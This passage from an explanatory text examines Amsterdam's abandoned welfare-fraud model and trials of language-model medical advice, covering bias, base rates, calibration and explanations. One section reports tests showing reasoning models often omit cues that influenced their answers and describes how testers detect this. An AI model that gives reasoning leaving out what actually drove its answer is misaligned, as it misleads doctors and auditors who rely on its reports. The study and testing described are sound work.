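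An invented example shows why this is hard to detect. Suppose 20 of 100 Dutch applicants and 20 of 100 non-Dutch applicants have made a serious mistake. Staff correctly label all 40 as worth investigating, but they also give that label to 10 non-Dutch applicants who made no serious mistake. A model that learns these labels perfectly will flag 20 Dutch and 30 non-Dutch applicants. Tested against the same labels, it appears to make no errors in either group, but it wrongly flags 10 of the 80 non-Dutch applicants who made no serious mistake.

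A readable model or a larger dataset would not fix this problem. The city could have measured it by having two investigators judge the same files independently, with names and nationalities removed, and counting how often they disagreed. It would also have needed to investigate a random sample of applications that looked unremarkable, because records of past investigations cover only people whom someone had chosen to investigate.

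### What a score of 0.56 meant

The selection of cases also distorted the base rate. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that staff had labelled more than 50 percent of the training cases as worth investigating, but flagged about 7 percent of people in their ordinary work. A model trained on those cases will overstate risk among the people staff ordinarily assess.

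The correction is easiest in odds:

real odds = odds from the score × (real base-rate odds / training base-rate odds)

Suppose exactly half the training cases were positive and 7 percent are positive in reality.

1. A score of 0.56 gives odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27.
2. The training base-rate odds are 0.50/0.50, or 1.
3. The real base-rate odds are 0.07/0.93, or 0.075.
4. The real odds are 1.27 × 0.075, or 0.096, which is a probability of 0.096/1.096, or about 9 percent.

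An official who read the 0.56 threshold as a probability would expect 56 percent of the people at the threshold to need an investigation. The corrected figure implies about ten needless investigations at that threshold for each useful one. The city would have had to set the threshold at 0.93 to flag only people with at least a 50 percent chance of needing an investigation.

In an additive model, this repair only subtracts 2.59 from the starting value and leaves every curve unchanged. It is the intercept update from the sepsis case, calculated from the base rates without waiting for outcomes.

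The 9 percent figure assumes, among other things, that the score is calibrated on the training data and that positive cases make up 50 percent of that data. If their share was 60 percent, a score of 0.56 would mean a 6 percent risk, which is below average.

The formula also assumes that sound applications in the training data resemble sound applications in general. They probably don't, because someone had found the training cases suspicious enough to investigate. If ordinary sound applications score lower than those in the training data, fewer of them will reach 0.56, and the true risk at that score will be higher than 9 percent.

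Staff flagged 7 percent of applications, but this differs from the true rate of applications that need investigating because staff flag some people needlessly and miss others. The table repeats the calculation for other rates, with half the training cases positive.

| True share worth investigating | Meaning of a score of 0.56 | Score that means 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4% | 0.97 |
| 7% | 9% | 0.93 |
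| 15% | 18% | 0.85 |

At any of these rates, a score of 0.56 means a much lower risk than it seems to.

### Four measures of the first model

The city tried its first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first model:

| | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
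|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | flagged / everyone in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged / flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive rate | wrongly flagged / those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged / everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of these measures, but Dutch applicants did worse on the false discovery rate (1 minus the positive predictive value), meaning that a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The model was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

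The city chose to equalize the false positive share across groups. It reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so every group should bear that burden equally. It rejected the false discovery rate, which it considered too narrowly focused on how efficient the predictions were. The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because an analyst only has to check the people flagged. Calculating the false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the people not flagged had sound applications.

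But the chosen measure made the disparity look smaller. The two measures are related by

false positive share = (1 − base rate) × false positive rate,

and the table implies that about 47 percent of the Dutch applicants and 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants in these data counted as worth investigating. The smaller pool of sound non-Dutch applications lowers that group's false positive share. By this measure non-Dutch applicants were 29 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged, compared with 70 percent by the false positive rate. If the city had equalized the shares at 13.7 percent, a non-Dutch applicant with a sound application would still have had a 34 percent chance of a flag, against 26 percent for a Dutch one.

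In live screening, the false positive share and the false positive rate would be almost equal if only a few percent of each group needed investigating, because almost all applications would be sound. The high base rates in the table therefore also suggest that these data were a poor guide to how the model would treat ordinary applicants.

### Reweighting the past

To reduce the disparity, the city reweighted the training cases and retrained the model. It gave more weight to Western applicants whom staff had judged worth investigating and less to non-Western applicants with the same label. It did the reverse for those judged not worth investigating.

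Suppose there are 100 past cases from each group, and staff labelled 40 of the Western and 60 of the non-Western applicants worth investigating. An analyst can give each case the following weight:

| | Worth investigating | Not worth investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 50/40 = 1.25 | 50/60 = 0.83 |
| Non-Western | 50/60 = 0.83 | 50/40 = 1.25 |

The weighted total in every cell is now 50. A feature that is merely more common in one group no longer helps predict the label, so the model is less likely to use it as a stand-in for nationality. The new weights correct the data if biased staff caused the difference between 40 and 60. If the groups really differed, the model would learn a false pattern from the new weights.

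On the old applications, reweighting almost eliminated the difference in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants, but the gap in false discovery rates grew. Lighthouse Reports calls such a trade-off mathematically guaranteed. This slightly overstates the result described in the reoffending case, which rules out equality on every measure but not improvement on several. The first model already had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for other applicants, and reweighting widened that gap. The city had not checked whether applicants had children.

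Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly overall and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. This is hard to test for because combining characteristics soon leaves too few applications in each group. Five yes-or-no characteristics produce 32 combinations, so the nearly 1,600 applications in the later pilot would have averaged about 50 per combination.

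### The live pilot

The reweighted model seemed fair enough for the city to continue, and internal tests suggested it was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. In the spring and summer of 2023, the city used it on real applications, so a flag could now lead to an investigation.

Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations, while the chance that a flagged application warranted one barely changed. The bias had reversed, with women 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The city's earlier review had found the same pattern in its caseworkers' decisions.

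Goelzer's account on Openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable, stating that the city's final evaluation found fewer false positives and apparently better performance than the old method, though the test for bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account is easier to check because it published the underlying counts. The sources also differ on how the model was compared with caseworkers. Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If so, the city could compare the pilot only with earlier periods, when the applicants may have been different.

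Chance could explain part of the reversal. Suppose half the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men. A rate 22 percent higher for women would be 12.2 percent, and the margin of error on that 2.2-point difference is about 3 points. If the model wrongly flagged 20 percent of the men, the difference would be just large enough to be statistically significant. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing, and more applications would have helped settle the question. But the city had made preventing discrimination a condition of continuing, and it could not show that the model met that condition. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city council agreed the following April.

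### What a higher threshold could have fixed

Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. Raising it would have reduced the number of investigations and might have improved the positive predictive value, but more cases would have been missed. The model flagged more applications than caseworkers did, with about the same predictive value. Since flagging more people usually means including weaker cases, the model may have ranked applications slightly better than caseworkers did.

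A higher threshold would not necessarily have removed the bias. If it had halved the rate of wrong flags for everyone, from 12.2 to 6.1 percent for women and from 10 to 5 percent for men, women would still have been 22 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged. Separate thresholds could have equalized the rates of wrong flags between groups, but only by treating applicants differently according to sex or nationality. The city had tried to avoid this by leaving both out of the model. Changing the thresholds also could not have corrected the judgements in the training labels.

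### The explanations shown to caseworkers

According to *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the official Dutch Algorithm Register, the tool showed which data had led it to label an application "worthy of investigation". One employee then checked whether the application deserved an investigation, a second carried out the investigation, and a third made the final decision. The city gave staff written instructions and training to discourage them from trusting the label too much.

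Such reasons could help an investigator decide what to check first, such as an applicant's several addresses. But neither Lighthouse Reports nor Openresearch.amsterdam reports a comparison between staff who saw the reasons and staff who did not, so the effect of the reasons on decisions is unknown. The pilot also reversed the order of a commit-first design, because employees received each application to check with the model's label already attached. This may have affected the pilot's results if some employees agreed with a label that they would not have chosen themselves.

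The reasons were poorly suited to revealing the faults that ended the project. "Several addresses" can accurately explain a score even if addresses count unfairly against one group, and an employee who reads one file at a time cannot see that pattern. She also cannot tell from the reasons that a score of 0.56 means 9 percent. The city and the journalists found the bias by counting errors in each group, which they could also have done with an opaque model.

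Openness about the model as a whole was more useful. The Participation Council could object to year of birth because the city had told it which variables the model considered, though a published list of inputs would have been enough for that. Reporters could work out how the model would score an invented applicant only because they had a copy of the model itself.

### An audit without the records

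*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that independent evaluations of working public-sector systems are rare. Privacy law is one obstacle. Amsterdam gave Lighthouse Reports the code and several versions of the model but could not share applicants' records. Instead, the journalists wrote tests for city staff to run on the real data, and received only totals. These totals were confusion matrices for eight demographic splits, such as gender and Dutch citizenship, on the training, pre-pilot and pilot data, before and after reweighting.

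Other agencies could copy this arrangement, but it requires trust in the agency, since the city could have sent false numbers. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that it had. It was more concerned that the city could not reproduce its own split of the data into training and test cases, and that some figures for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding could explain. Both sets of figures led to the same conclusions.

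Totals also limit what an auditor can learn. Separate matrices for women and non-Dutch applicants do not show how the model treated non-Dutch women. A matrix at a threshold of 0.56 does not show what would have happened at 0.80, so the published totals cannot confirm that a higher threshold would have solved the problem of excess flags. An auditor could get both answers by asking the city to run further tests, provided the groups were large enough to protect people's privacy. With counts in ten bands of the score, the auditor could also draw a calibration plot.

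### Whether the safeguards worked

The end of Smart Check was arguably a success for the city's safeguards. The test on old applications caught the first bias before it could hurt anyone. The live pilot then showed that the fix did not carry over to new applicants, and the city ended the project after about 1,600 applications. By its own rough estimate, it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Many governments never run such tests. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

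De Zwart thinks the aim itself was wrong. He told the city that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that nobody had shown it to be useful enough to justify that risk. Amnesty International (2023) similarly argues that experience shows such systems are almost impossible to develop without bias. The Participation Council's objection about proportionality would have applied even if the pilot had gone better and the model had been unbiased, because the city would still have been processing every applicant's data to find a few percent of cases.

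Critics of the decision to stop point out that the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, says that many of de Zwart's objections apply to caseworkers too. This criticism of the comparison is fair, but it doesn't make the model better. The City of Amsterdam's draft letter to the council, *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, lists safeguards for human decisions, such as having a second person check each one and offering optional training on prejudice. Neither measures whether the errors still fall unevenly, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the process.

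De Zwart suggested using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a model could have the same faulty labels and wrong base rate, and it would still process personal data. But someone wrongly flagged might get an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator.

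## Medical advice from a language model that states its confidence and reasons

Amsterdam's Smart Check turned the same 15 facts about every applicant into a single number. A large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, can by contrast take a patient's story in ordinary words and reply with a diagnosis, a percentage for its confidence and a page of reasons. Such models now do very well on written medical cases, but people who consult them usually do worse than the model does alone.

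Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. All could use their normal reference works, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group each physician was in scored the whole argument, including the findings for and against each diagnosis. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from −4 to 8 points. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 percent.

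That last figure comes from only three runs through the six cases, with a prompt that the researchers had refined in advance. The physicians wrote their own prompts, and some had never used GPT-4. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how well people used the model.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 British adults to imagine themselves in one of ten medical situations, such as having a sudden severe headache, then name the possible conditions and decide where to seek help. Participants used one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, significantly worse than the control group. They chose the right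 level of care about as often as the control group.

Some of the loss occurred because people left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of what the model needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of all conversations, well below their score when given the full scenarios. More was lost when people chose among the suggestions. Only 34 percent of the conditions the models mentioned were correct, compared with 39 percent of those in users' final answers, so people did little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

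The participants were acting out a script, and real patients might describe their own symptoms better. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are also old now, but a more knowledgeable model would not necessarily help someone who forgets to mention a stiff neck. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with simulated users, the models scored better, but those scores only weakly predicted the results with real people.

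### Trials that found gains

Newer trials with doctors are more encouraging. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists in France, on difficult kidney cases. The AI group gave their own diagnoses, saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5, and could then revise them. The control group worked without help. *From Tool to Teammate* tested a version of GPT-4 customized to work through cases with a doctor.

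Chanda and colleagues built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before answering, then links its answer to the sources. In their study, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and could change their own.

| Trial | Measure | Without the model | With it | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Score for diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 76% | 92% |
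| *From Tool to Teammate* | Diagnostic performance | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | Right diagnosis among three | 37% | 58% | 77% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Right answer on skin disease | 71% | 83% | about 88% |

The second row has two assisted scores because the trial tested two ways of working together. The 88 percent for CORA is calculated from the 192 questions that three physicians rated. In every row, the model alone scored higher than the doctors who used it, but these were written cases that somebody had already summarized, which suit a language model better than seeing patients in person would.

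The kidney trial had the largest gain, but its control group had no reference works, unlike Goh's. Before seeing any advice, doctors in the AI group had the right diagnosis among their three in 25 percent of cases, compared with 37 percent in the control group. The AI group may have had weaker doctors by chance, or its members may have tried less hard at first because they expected help. The fair measure of the benefit is therefore the 20-point difference between the groups, not the AI group's 32-point improvement on its own first answers.

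Doctors corrected their answers in 85 of the 178 cases where they were wrong and GPT-5 was right. Only 1 of 69 right answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion, so Bentegeac and colleagues call harm from the advice rare. But the 69 appear to be all the answers that were right at first (25.4 percent of about 272), including those where GPT-5 agreed with the doctor. If so, the rate among doctors who saw wrong advice must be higher, unless GPT-5 was wrong in all 69 cases. In the CORA study, doctors abandoned 17 of 48 right answers when the system was wrong.

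Other trials report gains. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* found that 92 physicians made better treatment decisions with GPT-4 than with reference works alone, and *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making* found an improvement among 249 physicians in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial in which doctors who had taken a course on AI scored 71.4 percent with a model and 42.6 percent without one. But training does not seem to protect people fully from bad advice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, describes a trial in which a model's errors still misled physicians trained in AI.

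### From written cases to clinics

The benefits look smaller in clinics, and smaller still when researchers measure patient outcomes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Arora and Singhal, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where a language model checked clinicians' notes and decisions for possible mistakes. Independent physicians judged that clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. OpenAI took part in the study, a quality improvement project. The tool's help with documentation could also have made the care look somewhat better to the physicians than it was.

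A later trial randomized 16 Kenyan facilities and had similarly mixed results. According to ReachMD's *Generative AI Decision Support in Kenyan Primary Care Trial* (2026), clinicians with the tool wrote better diagnostic notes and treatment plans, but the share of patients whose treatment failed within 14 days did not change significantly. Many primary care illnesses clear up whatever the clinician does, so better decisions may be hard to detect from treatment failure rates.

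In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied health workers at two Nigerian clinics who drafted a care plan, received a language model's comments and could then revise the plan. A physician on site examined the same patient and assessed the original and final plans without knowing which was which, and laboratory tests checked for common diseases. The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. On average, though, the advice did not significantly improve the plans' agreement with the physician's diagnosis, their detection of the tested diseases or the physician's ratings of them. Health workers were only slightly more likely to follow advice the physician agreed with than advice the physician disagreed with.

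The Nigerian result suggests that the health workers needed a way to tell good advice from bad. The two obvious options are for the model to give a confidence figure and a reason with its advice.

### Three sources of a confidence figure

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. An analyst with access to these can multiply them to get the probability of a whole answer:

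P(answer) = Π P(token_t | question and earlier tokens)

If the model gives "pulmonary" a probability of 0.6 and then "embolism" 0.9, the answer "pulmonary embolism" has a probability of 0.54. But the model might also have written "PE" with a probability of 0.2 or "clot in the lung" with 0.1. All three mean the same diagnosis, so its total probability is 0.84. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the analyst compares only the probabilities of the answer letters. If the model writes out its reasoning first, however, that text often already contains the answer, so the final token can have a probability near 1 even if the reasoning was weak.

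The easiest way to get a model's confidence in an answer is to ask for a percentage. This works even when the system's owner doesn't release token probabilities. But the model produces a figure like "90 percent" the same way it produces the rest of its text, and the number need not match how often such answers are right.

A third method is to ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and count how often the answers agree in meaning. Suppose 20 runs on a patient with chest pain give muscle strain 14 times, pulmonary embolism 4 times and pneumonia twice. The confidence in muscle strain is 70 percent, with a margin of error of about 20 points because there are so few runs. This takes 20 times as much computation as a single answer, and it doesn't catch mistakes the model makes consistently. If the model learned an outdated guideline, it may give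 the same wrong answer every time.

The runs should also vary the wording. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Repeating either message exactly might not have revealed how much the advice depended on the phrasing.

All three methods usually report confidence in the top answer, but the doctor may need the probability of a less likely but more dangerous diagnosis. If missing an embolism is 49 times as bad as ordering a needless scan, she should scan anyone whose risk of embolism is above 2 percent. A report of "muscle strain, 70 percent" leaves out that a fifth of the answers named an embolism. That fifth can't be treated as a 20 percent risk until someone has compared such figures with what patients turned out to have.

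### Testing the confidence

The calibration test is the same as for the sepsis score, except that the outcome is whether the model's answer was right. The figures below are invented.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 120 | 96 | 80% |
| 80% | 60 | 42 | 70% |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% |

This model is overconfident, with an expected calibration error of 0.12. Relabelling confidence scores of 95 as 80 and 80 as 70 would correct the overconfidence, but the scores would still barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.59).

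Calibration can also change between versions of a model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that, on a set of exam questions, the expected calibration error of the model's token probabilities rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after further training to make it a helpful assistant. *Large language model uncertainty proxies* (Savage et al., 2024) compared all three methods on medical questions, using GPT-4 and other models of that period. Agreement across repeated answers best separated right answers from wrong ones, and stated percentages were consistently too high. Newer models may behave differently, so a hospital would need to test the version it uses and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes it.

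An AI system's stated confidence seems least reliable when users need it most. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI systems. On some questions, a team answered first, saw two AI teammates' answers with confidence figures and explanations, and then gave a final answer. When teams based a revision on the confidence figures, they were right 52.3 percent of the time.

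In one example, two systems answered the same question, one with "carbon" at 93 percent confidence and the other with "nitrogen" at 87 percent. Only one answer can be right, so the probabilities cannot add up to more than 100 percent, but the two confidences add up to 180. Two systems that are well calibrated over all questions can still both be overconfident on the questions where they disagree. A designer who shows several opinions should therefore test calibration separately on those questions.

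Agreement between the two systems was a much better guide. Gor and colleagues report that teams were right every time they cited this agreement as their reason for revising an answer. But they also report that the two systems sometimes agreed on a wrong answer, and that teams then dropped their own right answer more than 10 percent of the time.

### Reasons that leave out what mattered

The reasons a language model gives for an answer may not describe how it reached that answer. Training rewards models for right answers and for explanations that people find convincing, and a model can get both rewards without reporting what influenced it. Its stated reasons still look more trustworthy than a heat map or a SHAP value because the model that gave the answer also wrote them.

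The reasoning can also affect the answer, since the model generates each new word based on the text so far, including its own. A tester can check for this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake and seeing whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning probably didn't affect it. A change shows that the reasoning had an effect, though factors it didn't mention could also have influenced the answer.

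The standard test for unmentioned influences plants one on purpose:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to another option, such as a note that a senior colleague suspects pneumonia.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the option in the cue.
4. Count how often the reasoning in these cases mentions the cue.

Some switches would have happened without the cue, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each. With the cue, 30 answers switch to the suggested option and 10 switch to one of the two other options the model had not originally chosen. Random variation accounts for about 5 switches to each of those two, so it presumably accounts for about 5 of the 30 as well, which leaves roughly 25 caused by the cue. If the cue appears in the model's reasoning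 for 6 of those 25, the disclosure rate is about 24 percent.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) ran this kind of test on two models trained to reason at length before answering. On average across six kinds of cue, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25 percent of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39 percent. Both models mentioned cues less often on harder questions. The developers have since replaced both models, and these rates do not carry over to their successors.

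In a hospital, a model that leaves an influence out of its stated reasoning could mislead a doctor. If a referral letter mentions pneumonia and the model's reasoning cites only the cough and the fever, the doctor will think that she has an independent second opinion, when the model may have taken the diagnosis from the letter. Even if a model usually disclosed the cues that were tested, this would not establish that it reports the influence of a patient's age, insurance or way of writing, though a tester can change each of these in turn and look for changes in the answer. Some products also show users a summary of the reasoning instead of the original, so the summary needs the same test.

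An unfaithful explanation can still be useful if it points to something the doctor can check, as the annotations on the head scans did. Faithfulness matters more to an auditor, who needs to know whether the model will give the same answer for the same reason next time.

### Fluent explanations against bare probabilities

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) directly compared explanations with probabilities. In the first experiment, 27 students chose the missing panel in grids of abstract shapes. They were right 37.0 percent of the time on their own, 49.8 percent after seeing an AI's answer, and 48.8 percent after also seeing an explanation of it. Their confidence rose only when they also saw the explanation.

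The second experiment randomly assigned 100 students to five groups of 20. One group worked alone, and the other four saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heat map, or the AI's probability for every option. Each student attempted ten hard puzzles, six of which the AI answered correctly. When the AI was wrong, students who saw written explanations answered correctly 16.2 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent for students who saw probabilities.

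That contrast may not be real, because differences in recovery from errors across the four groups with AI help were not statistically significant (p = .055). Overall accuracy did not differ significantly either. Also, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations and a network built for these puzzles supplied the probabilities, so one system's mistakes may have been easier to spot. If the difference is real, one likely reason is that a list of probabilities includes a second-choice answer, which users can consider if they doubt the first.

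Written explanations did much better in the third experiment, in which 80 students answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, explanations and probabilities, and the researchers again chose questions so that it answered six out of ten correctly.

| Display | Followed right answers | Recovered from wrong ones | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
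| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who read the model's explanations were more accurate than the model, whose accuracy was 60 percent. The paper reports the same test statistic for recovery and for accuracy, so one may be a copying error, but the gain in accuracy is large.

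Readers can check each step of a verbal argument against a verbal puzzle more easily than they can check a sentence about rotating triangles. The probabilities were also less informative in the logic experiment, because ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. Cohen and colleagues could not separate these causes, because the task, the model and the quality of the explanations all changed together.

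In the radiology experiment, radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without a language model. This comparison has a related difficulty, because asking the model to reason step by step also made it right more often (on 80 percent of cases, compared with 75 percent for the plain answer). *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that an advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for the model's higher accuracy, but reports no significant effect on cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong. When the model was wrong, radiologists followed it about as often with the reasoning (30 percent) as with the plain answer (25 to 31 percent).

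### Citations that a doctor can check

Citations let readers check a model's answer against outside sources. In the CORA study, physicians judged whether each cited source supported the system's answer. They judged that about four in ten did not. CORA was right on 92.9 percent of the questions where most raters found at least one supporting source, and on 65.8 percent of the others. A lack of supporting sources was therefore a useful warning that the answer might be wrong.

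The same check misled them when a source seemed to support a wrong answer.

| | A source seemed to support the answer | No source did |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Apparent support was associated with 93 corrected mistakes and 15 abandoned right answers, which is a good tradeoff as long as CORA is usually right. The study cannot establish that the citations caused either change, because they were not randomized and a doctor who already found CORA's answer plausible may have judged its sources more favorably. A trial that showed doctors the same answers with and without citations would settle this.

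Searching for sources raised GPT-5's accuracy slightly on exam-style questions, from 92.7 to 93.0 percent. On questions from case reports published after the model was trained, accuracy rose from 77.1 to 80.5 percent, and weaker models gained more.

The trivia tournaments also suggest that specific evidence helps. When an AI's explanation cited particular clues from the question, teams appropriately switched away from wrong answers 12 percent more often. This too is a correlation, and the better AI systems may also have written the more specific explanations. Gor and colleagues examined 57 features of the explanations and found that people tended to trust explanations with surface features, such as quotation marks and words shared with the question. Coherent reasoning was a better predictor of right answers. Of the leading features, only basing the explanation on evidence from the question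 predicted both trust and right answers.

A designer could therefore show the exact passage next to the claim it is meant to support, so that checking takes seconds. Goh and colleagues suggest also showing the strongest finding against the answer. None of these trials tested that, but it might help because doctors in the CORA study were most vulnerable when everything on the screen supported the same answer.

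### Declining to answer

A system can also decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. In the invented confidence table, a model that answered only at 95 percent confidence would answer 120 of 200 questions and get 80 percent of them right, compared with 75 percent if it answered everything. Five percentage points of accuracy is a small gain for leaving 40 percent of the questions unanswered. The gain is small because the model's confidence does not distinguish well between its right and wrong answers, and better calibration alone would not change that.

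CORA checks whether it has found enough evidence and searches again if it hasn't, so a natural rule would be to abstain when the evidence is still insufficient. After three rounds, it had enough for only 45.5 percent of the exam-style questions. Chanda and colleagues used only those questions to compare models with and without searching, so the reported accuracies do not apply to the rest. A clinic that adopted the rule would get no answer more than half the time, possibly for the patients it most needed advice about.

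Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the answers to the shape puzzles would have been under a rule that accepted the AI's answer when its top two probabilities were far apart and otherwise kept the student's. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5 to 69.5 percent. The rule avoided slightly fewer of the AI's mistakes than the students did (31.2 percent against 37.5), but it accepted 95 percent of the AI's right answers, compared with 76 percent for the students. The researchers applied the rule to answers they had already collected, so it needs to be tested on new people. In medicine, the same probability gap could be used to choose which cases also go to a second doctor, while leaving the decision with the first.

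### Gathering facts for a fixed score

A language model could instead find the facts that a validated score requires in the notes and let the score supply the probability. For the seizure score 2HELPS2B, it would look for a history of seizures in the record and for the other five items in the specialist's EEG report. If a nurse had written that the patient's right arm twitched yesterday, the model would propose one point and quote the sentence. A doctor could accept or reject each item, and the score's addition and risk table would not change. In the bail study, by contrast, the language model received the score's inputs and made the decision itself.

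This arrangement avoids several of the problems above. The percentage comes from a table that researchers have tested on patients, so nobody has to trust the model's own confidence. The list of points explains the result faithfully because the result is calculated from it. The model can also use the fixed list of items to decide what to ask, which could help with people like Bean's participants, who left out important symptoms.

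The extraction is the weak point. If the model gets each of six items right 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, about 26 percent of patients will have at least one wrong item (1 − 0.95⁶). A doctor can easily check an item the model found by reading the quotation for it, but she has to read the notes herself to catch an item it missed.

Better extraction can also make the score less well calibrated. When 2HELPS2B was validated, anything the records did not mention was counted as absent. A language model that also read old letters, or asked the family, would find seizure histories that the original data missed. More patients would then get the point for seizure history, and the risk at each total score could change even though every item was correct.

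None of the trials described above tested this combination. A hospital could start with a few hundred past patients whose outcomes it knows and have two people code the items by hand. It could then compare the model's items with theirs, checking especially for missed ones, and redraw the calibration plot using the scores from the model's items. If the comparison and the plot both looked good, the hospital could run the system on new patients before showing doctors any results. The language model could still explain the result to the patient in plain words, and a doctor could check that explanation against the points.
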